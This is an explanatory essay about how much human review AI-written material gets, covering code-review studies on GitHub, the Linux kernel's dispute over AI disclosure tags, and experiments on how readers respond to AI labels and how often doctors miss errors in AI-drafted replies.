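
Software projects, like auditors, keep a record of their checking, though mostly as a by-product of programmers discussing each other's code on websites and mailing lists that store every comment. This lets researchers measure how much review AI-written code gets, which would be much harder for clinical notes or police reports.

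### What an approval or a tag certifies

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a pull request displays the lines that a proposed change adds and removes. Other people, or AI reviewers, can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or click a button to approve the change. Someone with permission then merges it into the project. Many projects require an approval before a merge, but GitHub does not define what an approver must have checked. A developer can approve a thousand lines in ten seconds without commenting, so an approval shows little more than that a particular account clicked the button.

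The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, works mainly by email. Contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, and the maintainer of each part of the kernel decides which to accept. An accepted patch carries short lines called tags, which become part of the project's permanent history:

- **Signed-off-by** certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The full statement is called the Developer Certificate of Origin. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own tags.
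- **Reviewed-by** certifies that a named person carried out a technical review, told the author about any problems, and now considers the change worthwhile and free of known issues that should keep it out. The reviewer gives no guarantee that the code works.

Despite its name, the Signed-off-by tag is mainly a legal statement about where code came from. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding the tag, because only a human can legally certify the statement. It also requires the human who submits the patch to review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for the contribution. However, the tag doesn't show whether the submitter did this review.

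### How much review does AI-written code get?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61 percent had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59 percent had comments only from AI agents, 31 percent from both agents and humans, and 10 percent only from humans. Humans commented on about 16 percent of all the pull requests.

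Some of those human comments were not reviews. Of the 11,118 comments that people wrote, 28 percent were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, and 7 percent were commands to other automated tools or similar messages. The rest include criticism of the code, but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

The 61 percent figure may include changes that were never merged, because Duma and colleagues did not restrict their sample to merged ones. It also does not show that people neglect AI-written code in particular. In projects where the researchers could compare both kinds of author, 29 percent of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of the humans'. People had commented on about 30 percent of all the pull requests in each group. The high overall figure comes from the other projects, where about 74 percent of the agents' pull requests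 had no review. Perhaps many of these projects have a single developer who works with an agent and has no colleague to ask for a review.

The two groups differed in who did the reviewing. Humans were the only commenters on 8 percent of the reviewed pull requests from agents, compared with 25 percent of those from humans.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at whether the reviewer was independent. They sampled 3,000 GitHub projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, and retrieved the full histories of 2,860. They counted only merged changes and averaged the results across projects so that a few very large ones would not dominate.

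| Who reviewed the merged change? | Written by an AI agent | Written by a human |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of changes with no human review is similar for agents and humans. But someone other than the author or the developer who ran the agent looked at only about a quarter of the agents' changes, compared with nearly half of the humans'.

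That comparison treats the agent as a tool and the developer who prompted it as the author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that one could also treat the agent as the author. The developer then counts as an independent reviewer, and about 65 percent of the agents' changes have had independent review, compared with 48 percent of the humans'. This view has some merit, since a developer who did not write the code may read it more freshly than one who did. But the developer chose the task and wrote the instructions, and is unlikely to notice if the instructions were wrong, so treating the developer as the author is the better way to judge oversight.

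The averages also hide a sharp fall in unreviewed merges. Pooled together, projects merged more than half of the agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025, but only about 12 percent by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written changes. Over the same period, the median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, though human-written changes still took about eight hours. Projects that merged agents' work without human review also seem to have been selective, skipping review for 69 percent of the agents' changes to tests but only 25 percent of their bug fixes, which is roughly what one would want if time is short.

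Yu and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that individual reviewers of agents' code approve more and comment less over time. A larger share of changes may now be getting reviewed, but less thoroughly.

### Why a missing comment does not prove that nobody looked

Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell whether a person had silently approved it. A maintainer can read a change, run it locally, discuss it with a colleague in person and merge it without writing anything on GitHub.

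In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 of the agents' pull requests by hand to try to learn why projects had accepted or rejected them. All came from popular projects, and the researchers excluded any that only bots had reviewed. Of the 364 that were merged, 79 percent showed no round of feedback and correction, and no repairs by a reviewer. This could mean that nobody read them carefully, or that they needed no changes.

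The researchers found no visible reason, such as a critical comment or a failed test, for a third of the 353 rejections. Maintainers presumably had a reason for closing most of these, so they do make decisions about AI-written code without recording why. They may not always have read the code first, since they can reject a change the project no longer needs without looking at its quality.

AI-written code merged with no record of human review may still have been reviewed, so "no recorded review" is a more accurate label than "unreviewed". HL7 health records are ambiguous in the same way when they name no human verifier. Reviewers could remove the ambiguity by recording what they checked, for instance in a signed attestation, but this would take time, and they have the least to spare.

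### A company that doubled its output

Public projects show only work done in the open. A study by He and colleagues used internal records from a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The firm put no limit on spending on AI coding tools, so the results are probably close to a best case for output.

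The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably does not explain the whole increase. The researchers estimated that taking up AI raised a developer's pull requests to about 1.5 times their earlier level. They based this on comparisons of developers before and after they took up AI, and with colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, and the data cannot show how much of it was due to AI. By the end of the study period, the firm labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written.

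The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The firm handled this mainly by giving more of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Humans approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
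| AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold, more than the percentage did, because the firm was also producing more pull requests overall. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. The firm later produced 310 in the same amount of time, and about 99 of them had none.

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Three seems to have been about as many as a person had time for alongside other work. The extra pull requests got quick approvals, though some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

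Thorough review did not get faster. In 2026, the slowest tenth of changes that a human had commented on took more than about 73 hours from start to finish, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The firm kept its overall pace by putting fewer changes through thorough review, and late in the period it began to let automated systems approve some changes.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with the firm's AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, and drew about 9 percent more human comments. Human review declined for labeled and unlabeled pull requests alike. By then, the label could not have helped reviewers much in choosing what to read, because it was on nine in ten changes.

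### What the flat revert rate shows

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can "revert" it by merging another change that undoes it. If the firm had been merging a lot of broken code, one would expect more reverts. He and colleagues found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers who adopted AI opened about 1.4 times as many reverts, but their total output grew more, to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

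This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality after people stopped reading most changes closely. Developers tend to quickly remove code that crashes a customer's system within a day, and such quick removals apparently did not become more common relative to the amount of code.

It is much weaker evidence that the unread code was good. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and a security hole or a rare error in a customer's bill can go unnoticed for years. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, a larger increase than in pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the firm's bug reports, so they could not tell whether these fixes corrected old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

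In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other changes. But the author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. The increase in bug fixes therefore probably reflects a busy developer more than one repairing problems caused by the change, although the study's records did not show which files each fix touched.

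The study also compares the firm with its own past, and AI-labelled changes with others. It does not compare changes that a person reviewed with changes that no person reviewed, so it cannot show the effect of human review. AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or people's comments may seldom have prevented the kind of failure that leads to a revert.

Reverts also cannot measure whether anyone still understands the code. *3100 Opinions* mainly presents a theory of how AI changes code review, which Agarwal and colleagues built from blog posts and Reddit threads by people in the industry. Many of these writers thought that teams learn their own software by reading each other's changes. They argue that when AI writes the code and nobody reads it closely, the team builds up what they call comprehension debt, and later something breaks and no one knows why the code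 is the way it is. This seems plausible, but it is opinion, some of it from companies that sell review tools, and the researchers present their theory as something for others to test. The harm might take years to appear, and the firm's surge in AI-written code was less than a year old when the data ended.

### The Linux dispute over Assisted-by

If people cannot read everything, a label might at least help them choose what to read most closely. The Linux kernel tried this with an origin label. Its AI policy, which shipped with Linux 7.0 according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, asked contributors who had used AI to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the model's name and version.

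By July 2026 several kernel developers wanted to get rid of the AI tags. Christian Brauner complained that the tags had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Jeff Layton argued that it is better not to collect data without a clear purpose for it. Jakub Kicinski (2026), who helps maintain the networking code, wrote on the kernel's mailing list that he had set up his software to strip the tags automatically.

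Kicinski objected to the advertising, but his more serious objection was that the tag tends to be missing from the patches that most need a warning. He has found that inexperienced developers who simply trust the AI's output tend to leave it off, out of shame or because they want full credit, and he wrote that "this correlation kills the utility of the tag."

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a project receives 300 patches written without AI and 100 AI-assisted patches from careful contributors, and 5 percent of each group are faulty. It also receives 100 AI-assisted patches from careless contributors, and 30 percent of those are faulty. If everyone used the tag honestly, 17.5 percent of the tagged patches would be faulty, compared with 5 percent of the others, so it would make sense for a maintainer to concentrate on the tagged ones.

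Now suppose that 80 percent of the careful AI-assisted patches have the tag but only 20 percent of the careless ones do. The tagged group then contains 10 faulty patches out of 100, and the untagged group 40 out of 400. Both groups have a fault rate of 10 percent, so the tag no longer helps anyone find the faulty patches. If slightly fewer of the careless patches were tagged, tagged patches would be safer than untagged ones, and a maintainer who gave them extra scrutiny would be focusing on the safer group.

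Kicinski gave no figures, and the real proportions may be less extreme, but other maintainers had the same impression. In another exchange on the list (2026), a developer described contributors who seemed to deny using AI despite obvious signs. The developer said nobody could prove it, so the rule ended up punishing those who told the truth. The reply was that hiding AI use also has consequences, because kernel developers work largely on trust and will look harder at patches from anyone they suspect of deceiving them.

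Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior maintainers, wanted to keep the tag that discloses AI use in a patch. In remarks quoted by Koolstra (2026), he said he did not care which model people named, but wanted to know that a patch involved AI so he could review it accordingly. He already found the tag useful for many patches. If he suspected that someone had left it off, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them".

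The invented example weakens his position less than it may seem to. Even if tagged and untagged patches are equally likely to be faulty, AI may make different mistakes from people, and a reviewer who knows that AI was involved can look for those. In that case, the tag would not help the reviewer decide which patch to read first.

Kicinski's objection also applies mainly to labels that people add themselves. A hospital's AI scribe can label its own notes, so a hurried doctor doesn't have to remember to disclose the use of AI or be willing to. Someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot on a private phone has to disclose it themselves, as the kernel's contributors do. If they don't, an honest colleague's labeled letter will look more suspect than theirs.

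### Labelling what the AI did

Laurent Pinchart, whom Stoakes (2026) quotes in the same debate, suggested as a compromise that contributors replace the model's name with a few words on how they had used AI, such as "generate some test cases". Under the original rule, a developer who had AI translate a patch description could get the same tag as one who had it write everything. Another developer's sample entries, which Maiolino (2026) reproduces, ranged from translating a message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

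Few contributors are likely to admit to that last one. Konstantin Ryabitsev offered a partial answer in the replies to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*. He had found it easy to instruct an AI agent to add the details itself, in a form such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A careless contributor would then submit a labelled patch by default, and only someone who wanted to hide the AI's part would have to act. That would help with forgetfulness, but not with the shame and vanity that Kicinski described.

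Neither proposal would have recorded whether anyone had checked the result. Another part of the kernel's rules came closer. A September 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation instructs AI assistants that look for bugs to try to reproduce each one, and to say explicitly if they could not build or test a fix. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. A note that a fix is untested is a small review-status label that a maintainer can act on immediately.

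### How the dispute ended

In late July, Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, proposed a compromise by Brauner that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet was nervous about applying it without a consensus, and asked whether it would be enough to stop maintainers from removing the tags. The September documentation contains the shorter tag.

The same month, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, joked that AI was easy to blame for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could have been used to check this, but nobody had done so. A count of the tags would have been too low, since some contributors left the tag off and at least one maintainer removed it. Still, the episode gives some support to Layton's complaint that the project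 was collecting data without a use for it.

In October the Linux kernel maintainers decided to drop the AI tag requirement altogether. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, thought the change was certain to go ahead because key maintainers had already agreed to it, while Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described it as a proposal. Torvalds opposed a developer who wanted contributors to keep disclosing their AI use, according to the Developpez.com article *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA*.

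LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how people make their patches, but would rather read this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Layton had suggested the same thing in July, in a message that Pinchart (2026) quotes, partly because a letter allows more nuance than a tag. The letter stays in the mailing list's archive but not in the code's history, so reviewers will see it, while a later search of the history will not find it.

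LPAR objects that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code is to blame. This is a real loss, because if one model turned out to make a certain dangerous mistake, a full set of the original tags would have given maintainers a list of patches to re-examine, much as California's notice could do for police reports. But the shorter tag had already dropped the model's name, and the list would have lacked patches from contributors who didn't disclose their use of AI.

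Kernel developers have meanwhile put more effort into checking patches, whatever their origin. According to Posch, a bot called Sashiko now reviews code, and Kicinski announced in August that the project had secured a budget to use Meta's AI models on patches. Several models examine each patch, in the hope that they will not all report the same false problem. If most patches will soon involve AI, as they did at the firm that doubled its output, this is probably a better use of effort than pressing people to add a tag. But it makes the project more reliant on AI reviewers, and a Reviewed-by tag from a named person becomes the hardest part of the record to replace.

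### Kubernetes and systemd

Kubernetes, a large project that companies use to run software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help. It also forbids them to list AI as a co-author or add "assisted-by" tags, according to an LWN report quoted in Maiolino's message. Reviewers therefore learn about the AI help while they can still act on it, and the permanent record credits only people. Linux ended up with a similar policy, but without a firm disclosure requirement. Both policies have the same weakness, because a contributor can still use AI without saying so.

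The developers of systemd, which starts and manages the other programs on most Linux computers, have a different policy, which Brauner quotes at length in the same thread. It treats AI like any older tool for editing text. Contributors must take full responsibility for what they submit and be able to explain their choices. They should also do the thinking and planning before using the tool. Those who cannot show that they understand their code lose the maintainers' trust, and the project may exclude them.

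This avoids Kicinski's problem because it does not rely on anyone to confess. A maintainer can ask why a function takes a lock in one place and not in another, and the answer will usually show whether the contributor has thought about it. A contributor could get the answer from a chatbot, but would have to keep doing so through several rounds of questions. Maintainers must find time to ask, however, and AI now produces patches so fast that they can question only some contributors.

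The policy also works only when the author can be reached. A systemd maintainer can hold a patch for a week while waiting for a reply. But a pharmacist who reads an AI-drafted discharge note at night has to decide about a drug before the doctor who signed the note is back on duty.

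## Do readers act on the labels?

Suppose that discharge note is labelled "AI draft, not reviewed". The pharmacist may not see the label, or she may see it and feel less sure of the note but still dispense the drugs it lists. She may also compare the list with the patient's chart, and only this response is likely to catch an error like "Continue tacrolimus". Oversight depends on such checks, but few experiments on AI labels measure whether readers make them. Most measure how far readers trust or believe the labelled item.

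### Noticing the label

Some readers miss or skip labels even when told to read them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, put a notice about AI use at the top of short news articles and instructed participants to read it first. Six of the 40 participants later said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. The researchers left those six out of their analysis, so the study's other results describe only attentive readers.

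People who see a label may also forget it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photo or an AI image, and credited or labelled some of the pictures. Participants were poor at recalling where the picture had come from.

In the code-review experiment reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), an AI label had no effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, but some reviewers may have overlooked the label. The researchers did not ask participants directly whether they had noticed it. They searched the reviewers' optional comments instead, and found that 28 of 238 comments on labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on unlabelled code. Some reviewers had clearly seen the label, but the count doesn't show how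 many.

### Trusting the author or the text less

People tend to trust someone less after that person admits to using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that this result was consistent across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and that rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

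These experiments measured trust in the person who used AI. A doctor is worse off if her colleagues trust her less for using an AI scribe, but her notes are no safer unless those colleagues also check them.

Labels have a weaker and less consistent effect on what readers think of the text itself. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative British sample, found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a policy message that was attributed to an AI model, attributed to a human expert, or unlabelled. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, with or without a label, even though most participants believed the labels (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label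 on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*).

Part of the distrust comes from what readers assume the label means. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. An AI label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was under a third of that of a "false" label. It disappeared when the researchers explained that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources, and that AI had written only a first draft. It remained when they said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or gave no explanation.

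Such an explanation corrects an unfair impression when a newspaper has careful editors. But in a hospital, "AI wrote the first draft" is also true of a note that nobody has read since, and an explanation that makes readers comfortable with the label could remove the caution the label was meant to produce.

### Telling readers that a human reviewed the text

Prajod and colleagues tested notices of different lengths. All participants first read some articles without a notice. One group then saw a single line, such as a statement that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The other group saw a full paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Unusually, the study measured checking separately from trust, by letting participants spend tokens to see an article's source.

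| | No notice | One line | Paragraph stating human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The mention of human review did not prevent a loss of trust, at least for lifestyle articles. It may still have reduced the loss. The paragraph that mentioned review was also longer and gave more detail about the AI, which could have lowered trust, and nobody saw that paragraph without the sentence about review.

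The rise in checking is encouraging, but using a token revealed only the source article's headline and its publisher's logo. In interviews, more participants said they had used tokens because the topic interested them than because they doubted the article. Participants always saw the articles without a notice first, so they may have used more tokens later because they had got used to them. The analysis included only 34 participants, so the differences could easily change in a larger study.

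In a trial described in Trusting News' *New research*, newsrooms put AI notices on real stories, and most of the notices said a journalist had reviewed the text. The trial's survey asked readers whether the notice made them trust the story more or less. It did not ask whether they had checked anything.

Other experiments vary how much of the work AI did. A University of Kansas team tested five bylines. Its lead researcher, Steve Bien-Aimé, concluded in *Readers more likely to distrust news from AI articles* (2024) that what mattered was "how much work [readers] thought the human did". In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) compared notices about different tasks done by AI and measured perceived trustworthiness among 683 participants.

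No published experiment seems to have given readers the same AI draft under labels that state different degrees of review, such as "unreviewed", "checked by one expert" and "independently reviewed". The closest evidence comes from the studies of preprints and audited accounts, in which people had written the material and the researchers measured credibility, confidence or lending decisions. It is therefore still unknown whether graded labels make people check material in the lower tiers more carefully, though an experiment to find out would be fairly cheap.

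### What happens to items without a label

A warning on some items can make the others seem more accurate. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named and tested this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first study, 5,271 Americans judged 12 true and 12 false news headlines, and one group saw a "disputed" warning on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perceived accuracy of false headlines was 0.220 among people who saw no warnings. Among people who saw warnings, it was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for those without.

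The second study used a bolder mark and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines, and another also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true ones.

| Would consider sharing a false headline | Stamped "FALSE" | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
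| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", 38.3 percent of participants thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, although the instructions said unchecked headlines would also be unmarked. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut this share to 16.0 percent and removed the implied truth effect.

Some extra trust in unmarked items is reasonable. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers find and mark 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 unmarked headlines, 50 are true, so a reader is right to raise their estimate that an unmarked headline is true from 50 to 62.5 percent. Pennycook and colleagues showed with a formal model that any reader who updates their beliefs consistently will adjust this way. The harm is that readers also trust the 30 unmarked false headlines more, and that some readers overestimate how much the fact-checkers have covered.

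The net effect of warnings depends on what fraction of false items get one. In the second study, a warning cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, and the absence of one raised sharing by 6.4. If a fraction *t* of false headlines have warnings, the two effects cancel when 13.7*t* = 6.4(1 − *t*), at about 32 percent. Below that, warnings would increase overall sharing of false headlines. The same calculation for the first study gives about 21 percent. These thresholds are rough, because the absence of a warning may raise sharing less if readers know that few items get checked.

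Later studies have produced mixed results on whether AI labels have the same side effect. In one condition, Altay and Gilardi labelled only half of the AI-generated headlines and found no significant change in how people rated the rest. They found no spillover in their second experiment either. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) did report a spillover. Its 1,354 American and European participants saw social media posts that paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. Those who saw AI labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

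Höltervennhoff and colleagues had hoped that labels would make people think harder about every post. But participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding what was false, although it described only how the picture was made.

If AI drafts work the same way, a hospital that labels the notes from its official scribe could make an unlabelled letter from a doctor's private chatbot look safer. The study with text found no such effect. Text is closer to what hospitals produce, but a headline is still very different from a clinical note. The risk seems greatest where careless people leave labels off, as Kicinski believes happens in the Linux kernel, because the unlabelled items then don't deserve the extra trust.

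The "TRUE" stamps suggest a remedy that an origin label can't provide. If reviewed notes carry their own mark, such as "doses checked by a pharmacist", readers have less reason to assume that an unmarked note has been checked. The drawback is that people also became less willing to share true headlines that had no mark. In a hospital, sound but unchecked notes would lose some credibility, which is probably appropriate for a dosing table but unhelpful for a list of appointment times.

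### Checking harder

Some of the few direct measurements of checking come from studies of code review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of reviewers as they read code that the researchers had labelled as written by a language model. The label was linked to longer reviews but not to closer scrutiny. Some participants also changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logic errors in labelled code and watched for untidy or inconsistent code instead, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. One developer reasoned that tests usually catch human mistakes, but that AI code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

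A note such as "drug list not compared with the chart" leaves readers less to guess, because it points them all to the same check, whatever they think of AI.

In an experiment on polished AI drafts, Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, randomly assigned 903 office workers to one of three versions of a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. One version was rough, another was polished with AI, and the third was polished with AI and also had the marker "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. All three had two deliberate flaws. The plan had no way to get staff to use a new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site rather than by fewer requests.

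Polish made the flaws harder to find. Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version spent 62 percent longer on the review than reviewers of the rough version, but they were 22 percent less likely to flag the first flaw and 15 percent less likely to flag the second. They were also 18 percent less willing to give feedback. Adding the marker to the polished version cut the share who saw the proposal as finished from 37 to 21 percent and returned willingness to criticise to the level for the rough version.

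Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish. Its published results support this for willingness to criticise, but they don't include how many flaws the third group found, and a reader who is happy to comment can still miss a flaw. The request for feedback may also explain much of the effect, since no group saw the marker without it. Managers and workers over 45 found the flaws about equally well with or without polish, so the marker might add little for senior clinicians or judges.

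A label that gives an error rate might guide checking better than a one-word label. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers in 540 separate sessions. Checking every line of a draft took 27 minutes and missing an error wasted 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. The reviewers checked more as the stated rate rose, though their choices did not exactly match this calculation. At 5 percent, where a full check saved only slightly more time than it took, 54 percent of them checked every line. The author warns that these results are not direct evidence about people, who are often worse at using such figures.

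### Repeated warnings

Readers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly everything. Hospitals have this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are sensible because the doctor already knows about the risk, but doctors can get into the habit and also override alerts that matter.

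Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But their responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which suggests that they were not simply getting used to them. The main problem seems to have been the number of uninformative alerts.

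People do heed other kinds of warnings less simply because they have seen them often. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) found that phone users heeded warnings about app permissions less and less over three weeks, though the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. Changing the appearance suits a pop-up better than a review label, which readers need to recognise at a glance.

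Sorting warnings by severity looks more useful. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two academic hospitals and found that doctors complied with 29 percent of drug-interaction alerts at the hospital that graded them by severity and 10 percent at the one that treated them all alike. Other differences between the hospitals could have contributed, but the gap is large. It suggests keeping prominent labels for drafts where an error could hurt someone and recording the status of the rest less visibly.

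The effect of a warning can wear off as people forget it. Fake-news warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time", according to the full title of *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*. A doctor who reads a labelled draft may remember the diagnosis days later but forget the label.

### Why an author might leave the label off

Johnson (2025), in *The difficulty of tracking and interpreting AI usage labels*, describes the conflict as a technical writer. He likes to tell reviewers when he has used AI because they will check confident-sounding statements more closely, and he would rather accept their bias than publish an error. But he worries that a senior manager who sees "AI-generated" will conclude that AI did all the work and that the company no longer needs to pay a writer.

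Schilke and Reimann's results sharpen his dilemma. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust if someone else exposes their use of AI than if they disclose it themselves. An author who cares only about trust will therefore stay silent if:

chance of exposure < loss from disclosing ÷ loss from being exposed

If being caught concealing AI use harms an author twice as much as disclosing it, the author is better off concealing it whenever the chance of being caught is below one half. The chance is usually that low for a short letter or report, because it is hard to prove that AI wrote the text. Raising the penalty for concealment helps only if somebody can detect the concealment. The more strongly readers react to a label, the more an author gains by omitting it.

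Atlassian's "Early Draft" marker avoids some of this. Reviewers were slightly more likely to credit the author of the polished proposal with high effort when it carried the marker (69 percent) than when it did not (64 percent), so adding it carries little risk for an author who wants comments. It is riskier for someone who wants quick approval, because it invites objections that would delay the report.

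An author who wants to remove an "unreviewed" label can do so honestly by having someone check the draft. But the wish to remove the label could also lead authors to look for the quickest check that counts.

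## Does "human reviewed" mean that someone checked?

For many documents, a signature alone counts as human review. When a doctor signs an AI-drafted note, a California officer signs an AI-assisted report, or a developer approves a code change without comment, the record shows that a human reviewed it. How much these reviews achieve depends on how often signers actually read the content and what share of the errors they catch when they do.

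share of errors caught = share of items read × share of errors caught in the items read

If a hospital's doctors read 90 percent of their notes and catch 40 percent of the errors in those they read, review removes 36 percent of all errors. Doctors who read 45 percent but catch 80 percent get the same result. Both hospitals can use the same label, but the first needs to make errors easier to find and the second needs its doctors to read more notes. Multiplying the two rates is a simplification, because people skim and may read most closely where they expect trouble.

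Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct text. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on legal AI, therefore recommends measuring how often people accept correct output as well as how often they catch incorrect output.

### Doctors answering patients

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

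PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 doctors would catch four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. In a survey afterwards, 90 percent agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

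A doctor who sent a draft unedited may not have read it, or may have read it and agreed with it. For each faulty draft, at most 45 percent of the doctors sent it unedited, and at least 65 percent missed the error. So at least 20 percent edited the draft but left the error in. These doctors had presumably read some of the draft, so not all the misses can be explained by doctors sending drafts unread.

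Doctors may be choosier in practice than in the simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot in which doctors used 17.5 percent of the AI drafts, and only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. The drafts they discarded could not mislead patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation had a serious error, which is probably well above the usual rate and should have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be at work.

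### Where reviewers did better

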